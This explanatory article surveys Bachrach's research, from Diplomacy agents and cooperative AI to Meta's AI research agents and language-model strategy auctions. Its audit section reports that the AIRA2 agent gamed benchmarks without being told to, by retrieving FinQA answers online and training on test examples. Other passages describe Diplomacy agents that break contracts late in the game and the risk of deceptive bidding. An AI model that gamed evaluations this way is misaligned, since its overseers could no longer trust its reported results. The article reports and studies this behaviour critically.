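An advantage of 1.7% is very small. It means winning roughly 14.5% of games, against 14.2% for each Sanctioning Agent. The agent waits until its opponents are already weak before breaking a contract, so the last row does not show that breaking a contract produces a win in half of all games. People sometimes play Diplomacy the same way, keeping their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game.

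Sanctions therefore make broken contracts rare but do not remove the incentive to break them. Imposing sanctions also disadvantages the agents that do it, so an agent could gain by leaving the punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to a stable equilibrium but not quite at one. They suggested that repeated games or reputation systems could also help.

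In these experiments, honesty means only keeping formal contracts, each between two agents for a single turn. The agents cannot explain a plan, ask a question or give a misleading hint. By contrast, Meta AI's Cicero agent, announced two weeks earlier, negotiated with people in ordinary language. Meta AI (2022) reported that Cicero scored more than double the human average in online Diplomacy and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

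### The case for a science of cooperation

While this work was under way, Bachrach helped to argue for cooperation as a research field. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) defines cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Bachrach is the third of its eight authors, who also include Graepel. They prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop programme, given in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops*, also includes a paper Bachrach wrote with Ian Gemp and others on reducing the price of anarchy, the loss a group suffers when its members each pursue their own interests.

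Dafoe and colleagues argued for a separate field partly because machine learning had concentrated on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games are easier to analyse, but they give agents no reason to cooperate. In a standard classification of simple two-player games into 144 types, the great majority give the players some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10 to 15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research went to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers. They also argued against waiting, because early AI systems could establish conventions that are hard to change later.

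Bachrach and his co-authors divide the skills needed for cooperation into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. For instance, a driver who wants to cross several lanes of traffic may need another driver to make room, and that driver may agree only if the first can promise not to stop in the gap. The Diplomacy contracts address the same commitment problem, and the sanctions work like an informal social norm.

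Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperative AI from alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the preferences its user intends. They describe alignment as a "vertical" problem between a person in charge and a machine, and cooperation as mainly a "horizontal" problem among parties whose interests all count. Suppose two companies each have a negotiating program that serves its owner perfectly. Both programs are aligned, but they may still miss a deal that would benefit both companies because neither side can trust the other's promises. Cooperative AI takes the parties' preferences as given, so it can't correct harmful ones.

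Cooperative skill can even make agents more dangerous, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge. Sellers who cooperate well can collude to raise prices, and criminals can use reputation systems too. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, one that communicates convincingly can deceive, and one that makes credible promises can make credible threats. These harmful abilities are hard to separate from useful ones, because cooperation often depends on punishment, as it did among the Sanctioning Agents.

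Dafoe and colleagues still expect broad improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive power tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They also argue that larger cooperative groups seem to have been more effective than smaller rivalrous ones in evolution and human history. The claim about coercion depends on the skills spreading fairly evenly. If only one side acquires them, it can exploit the other, as the Conditional Deviators did. They treat the effect of unequal power as an open question.

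Bachrach was also the second of six authors on *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, a 2021 commentary in Nature. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the commentary argues that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. It calls for more work on cooperative games, social norms and tools that help people cooperate, in collaboration with social and natural scientists.

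These joint positions do not show which arguments were Bachrach's. *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a DeepMind post by Bachrach and Kramár (2022), is closer to a personal statement because it has only two authors. They write that cooperation among AI agents, or between agents and people, requires research on how agents might strategically break agreements. They present sanctions as a way to encourage honesty, but warn that cooperation can still erode if agents lose out by punishing others. They also call trustworthy AI "an extremely important topic" and see games as a safe place to study conflicts between cooperation and competition.

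Two remarks in an interview are Bachrach's alone. They appear to come from an IEEE Spectrum article of February 2021, which Griffin reworked that December. Bachrach said of the no-press agents, "They get that in order to win, they have to work with others." The experiments support the narrower claim that the agents sometimes helped opponents when this improved their own chances. Asked about the full game, he said agents would need to make progress in understanding other minds and in communicating their preferences, goals and plans. Researchers could then study human institutions, he added, but "these are early days". *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, an online post written the day Meta announced Cicero, quotes the second remark and gives its date.

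### Later work on comparing agents

Negotiation remained a weak point of Diplomacy programs after Cicero. A University of Southern California study, described in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), found that AI players dominate the game but are not strong at negotiation and communication.

Bachrach's later work with Lanctot, Gemp and Kate Larson applied voting theory to the evaluation of AI agents. An agent may do well on one task and badly on another, so an average score can be misleading. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, preprint 2024, published 2025) presents a method that can treat each task as a voter who ranks the agents. The classical Kemeny-Young rule picks the overall ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs of agents. Finding that ranking is NP-hard, and 16 agents already allow about 21 trillion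 rankings. The new method gives each agent a numerical rating and replaces the count of disagreements with a smooth curve, so a computer can improve the ratings step by step. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the method to rank 16 game-playing algorithms, with 19 test games as the voters in one comparison and 360 computer-generated games in another.

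## AI research agents at Meta

DBLP still gives Bachrach's affiliation as Google DeepMind, but his recent papers place him at Meta. He had moved by July 2025, when *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) included a Meta e-mail address for him. He may have moved earlier, because DBLP lists papers he wrote with Meta researchers from February 2025. The June 2026 version of *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives his affiliation as Meta Superintelligence Labs, while *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, August 2026) lists him at FAIR. The exact date of his move and his job title are not known.

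Large teams did most of this work, and the papers give little detail about Bachrach's part. He is the last of 26 authors on the July 2025 paper and one of its four corresponding authors. He is also one of 33 authors on the August 2026 paper, but not one of those marked as leads, core contributors or supervisors.

### Searching for a better program

An AI research agent is a language-model system that proposes, codes and tests machine-learning experiments by itself. It typically works in a loop:

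1. Choose an earlier solution, which is a program that trains a model for the task.
2. Have a language model change the program.
3. Run the new program and score the model it trains.
4. Store the program with its score, and repeat until time runs out.

Toledo and colleagues use "search policy" for the rule that selects a solution and "operators" for the kinds of change. Draft writes a first solution, Debug repairs a program that fails, Improve changes one that works, and Crossover combines two. AIDE, the leading agent at the time, used a greedy policy, which always picks the solution with the highest score. Toledo and colleagues varied the policy and the operators separately to find out which limited AIDE.

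One alternative policy was evolutionary. It keeps a population of solutions, favours those with high scores as parents and replaces the weakest with their offspring. Another was Monte Carlo tree search, which also gives neglected solutions a chance. Starting from the first solution, it repeatedly moves to the descendant with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

Here Q is the branch's average score, n is its number of visits, N is its parent's number of visits, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose c is 0.25 and the parent has had 20 visits. A branch with an average of 0.80 after 16 visits gets about 0.91, while a branch with an average of 0.70 after 4 visits gets about 0.92. The search therefore tries the second branch, although its average is lower.

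The test was MLE-bench lite, a set of 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU, a chip used to train such models. An attempt succeeded if its result was good enough for a medal.

With AIDE's operators, changing the search policy made almost no difference. Toledo and colleagues then wrote new operators that prompt the agent for simple solutions first and more complex ones later. To encourage variety, when the agent improves a solution, it sees only earlier attempts to improve that same solution. The new operators raised the greedy agent's medal rate from just under 40% to 45.5%, and combining them with tree search gave the best result, 47.7%.

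The software around the agent mattered at least as much as the new operators and tree search. AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model had a published medal rate of 35.2%, but it reached 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own environment, AIRA-dojo. That gain is larger than the combined gain from the operators and search. A later version of AIRA-dojo raised the best agents' medal rate to 55%. Some of the success may also come from memorization, because the language models could have seen discussions of these competitions in their training data.

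*FML-bench* (2026), which compared six research agents on 18 tasks, also found that elaborate search is not enough by itself. A simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Greedy search tended to do better where improvements were plentiful, while broader search tended to do better where they were rare.

### Lucky scores

An agent cannot see the test data that will decide its final result, so it relies on a validation score measured on held-back training data. This score depends partly on luck. If a hundred solutions were equally good, the one with the highest validation score would be the luckiest, and an agent would build on it and submit it.

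Toledo and colleagues found that the agents' medal rates would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points if they had submitted whichever of their solutions had the best test score. For tree search and evolutionary search, this would have removed the whole disadvantage of not seeing the test scores. Over 24 hours, AIDE's validation results kept improving while its test results levelled off and even fell slightly. The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the agent was adapting to chance patterns in its data.

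The team's next system, AIRA₂, led to a different explanation. As Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) describe in *AIRA2*, agents no longer score their own solutions. The system splits the labelled data once and keeps that split throughout. Agents train on 80%, a separate program scores their solutions on a hidden 10%, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final submission. Test results kept improving even when the final solution was chosen on the data used in the search, whereas overfitting to those data should have made the results steadily worse. Choosing on the unseen 10% made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the earlier decline came from inconsistent scoring. Agents had been using different splits of the data, and bugs in their scoring code sometimes produced perfect scores.

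AIRA₂ made two other changes. It runs eight agents in parallel, each with its own GPU, and all of them draw on a shared population of solutions. It also replaces the fixed operators with agents that can inspect data, run small experiments and fix errors before they submit a solution. Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed one feature at a time and tested each version on 30 Kaggle competitions. The table gives the average percentile on the competition leaderboards, where 100 is first place:

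| Version, all using Gemini 3.0 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Fixed operators | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Agents score their own solutions | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Agents start afresh each time | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Reliable scoring made the largest difference over long runs. Eight GPUs helped much less when the agents could not build on one another's solutions, and after 72 hours that setup was barely ahead of a single GPU. The interactive agents mainly saved time, since fixed operators nearly matched them by the end.

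With the newer Gemini 3.1 model, AIRA₂ scored 81.5 after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for its strongest rival, CobraAgent. That lead depended on more hardware. CobraAgent used one GPU for the 24 hours, while AIRA₂ had used the same amount of GPU time after three hours, when it scored 71.7. CobraAgent also won medals in more of its attempts (79% against 72%), though far fewer of its medals were gold.

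Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula for the percentile P that N agents reach after t hours:

P = 100g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With logarithms to base 10, the formula predicts a score of about 74 for eight agents after 24 hours, close to the measured 71.8. It also implies that the best number of agents grows with the square root of the available GPU time, so it doubles when GPU time quadruples. The formula is less reliable for small differences. It predicts a gain of about 4 points at 24 hours from using eight agents instead of four, but the measured gain was 0.6. It also assumes that the score would reach 100 with unlimited time or agents, so it can't be used as evidence that this would happen.

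### Records that did not survive an audit

Kaggle competitions have a fixed format, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested AIRA₂ on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers. AIRA₂ beat the best published result on 11 of them. The team then read the code behind those 11 results and found problems in five.

The worst case was FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the original dataset, extracted the answers and matched them to the test questions. It scored a perfect 1.0, while the best published score was 0.78. On another task, it trained on data that included the test examples. Other cases were less clear-cut. For a programming benchmark, for instance, it chose a ready-made model that had probably been trained on similar or identical problems.

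The agent cheated without being told to, and hiding the answers inside the test environment could not prevent this when the same answers were available online. The six results without such problems included four predictions of molecular properties, for which the agent trained its models from scratch. On one of these tasks, it reduced the error by 29%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that its methods were mostly skilful combinations of known techniques.

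### Choosing which experiment to run

A language model can write a new experiment in minutes, but running it may take hours. AIRA-dojo normally writes one candidate at each step and runs it. Foster and colleagues had it write 15 and added a research preference model, a language model with no special training, to choose the most promising. They had found that language models were unreliable at predicting a candidate's actual score, so the preference model instead picks the better of two candidates at a time in a knockout tournament. It also receives earlier solutions with their scores.

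One version decides by reasoning about the plans and code. The other first runs pilot experiments of up to five minutes, such as training for fewer rounds. Foster and colleagues tested both on 20 AIRS-Bench tasks, with ten 24-hour runs per task. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst result of any agent and 1 is the best published result.

The unguided agent averaged 0.684. Reasoning alone raised the average to 0.711, and pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. Both versions reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours. Foster and colleagues also ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra time. This reached 0.748, so the pilot experiments achieved about 70% of its gain over the unguided agent.

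The advantage is modest in any single run. On a randomly chosen task, a guided run beat an unguided one about 59% of the time, and the 95% confidence intervals extended almost down to 50%. The time limits also excluded the language model's thinking time, which was about 40 minutes a day for the reasoning version. Subtracting that time lowered the score only to 0.708.

In a separate test on pairs of past solutions, five-minute pilots identified the better one 78.5% of the time. Single language models that only reasoned about the code were right 65 to 67% of the time. Four-hour pilots were right 84% of the time, but they would have taken too much of the agent's day.

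Foster and colleagues also report two new records. One is 95.7% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, against a previous best of 94.2%. The agent reached this score by prompting an existing Qwen2.5 model and taking a majority vote over ten attempts, the same principle as in Bachrach's Crowd IQ study. This record needs the kind of audit that AIRA₂ received, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues had warned that a closely related Qwen model had probably been trained on SVAMP problems.

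### An auction for language models

Game theory is more visible in the strategy auctions that Bachrach developed with Lisa Alazraki, William Shen and Akhil Mathur. The problem is again how to spend a limited budget, this time by choosing between large and small language models. Alazraki and colleagues used four Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The largest costs about seven times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the smallest.

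They tested the models on 753 search and programming tasks, which human experts had taken between a few seconds and an hour to solve. On the easiest tasks, the smallest model succeeded about 90% as often as the largest. On the hardest, it succeeded only about a fifth as often. A cheap model is therefore a good choice for some tasks and a poor one for others, and the auction tries to tell them apart before any model starts work:

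1. Each model writes a short plan for the task, which serves as its bid.
2. The system estimates the cost from the model's price and the length of its plan, since longer plans tend to lead to longer and less reliable work.
3. It estimates the value from marks of 0 to 5 that all four models give each plan, including their own, and from a statistical measure of how varied the plan's wording is.
4. The plan with the lowest cost minus value becomes the provisional winner.
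5. Models cheaper than the winner look at winning and losing plans from similar past auctions and may submit a better one.
6. The final winner carries out its plan.

Suppose the largest model's plan has a cost of 1.1 and a value of 4.2, and the smallest model's plan has a cost of 0.2 and a value of 3.0. Cost minus value is −3.1 for the largest model and −2.8 for the smallest, so the largest model leads with the lower result. If the smallest model then improves its plan to a value of 3.4 at the same cost, its result falls to −3.2 and it wins the task.

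On search tasks, the auction succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the largest model alone, and cost 42% less. On programming tasks, it succeeded 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the largest model, and cost 25% less. Most of the gain in accuracy came from comparing plans, since the system beat the largest model on both kinds of task even without step 5. The memory of past auctions added the rest. Bidding and judging used less than 1% of the total computation on average.

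Alazraki and colleagues then used the Shapley value to measure what each model contributed. They treated the models as players in a coalitional game, where a coalition's value is the success rate of an auction limited to its members. Four players form only 16 coalitions, so the random sampling Bachrach used in his doctoral work is unnecessary. On the hardest programming tasks, the largest model contributed 66% of the total without the memory and 30% with it, while the smallest model's share rose from zero to 9%. Without the memory, the largest model had the highest Shapley value even on tasks where the system chose it less often than another model. Alazraki and colleagues attribute this to its work as a judge.

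These models have no owners and gain nothing by winning. If companies entered their own models in such an auction, a bidder could write a misleadingly short plan or give its rivals low marks, and the rules provide no incentive to be honest. Bachrach and Rosenschein had studied this problem in their first project together.

Bachrach also applied code-writing models to games in a five-page paper for IJCAI 2025, an international AI conference. He is the first of its 14 authors, several of whom also worked on the research agents. The paper combines "Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play", in the words of its title, to refine strategies in games. In self-play, a program improves by playing against itself or its earlier versions, as the Diplomacy agents did. People can read a strategy written as code much more easily than one stored in a neural network.

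### AI that improves AI

Research agents could eventually speed up the development of the language models they run on. The agents in these papers train other models, while their own language model stays the same. They are not far from training their own, however. An agent fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter language model for one of the records in the August 2026 paper, and Toledo and colleagues suggest training the agents' own language models as future work. DBLP also lists a 2025 paper by Minqi Jiang, Andrei Lupu and Bachrach called *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*.

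Bachrach has made no known public statement on the risks of such self-improvement. The research-agent papers deal with narrower dangers. Toledo and colleagues ran each agent in an isolated container to prevent data leaks and interference with other programs, and allowed internet access only for downloading software packages and trained models. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that scores from autonomous agents need auditing and that benchmarks must account for agents that exploit them. The three papers list limitations such as contaminated data, computing costs and narrow testing, but not the possibility that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to supervise it.
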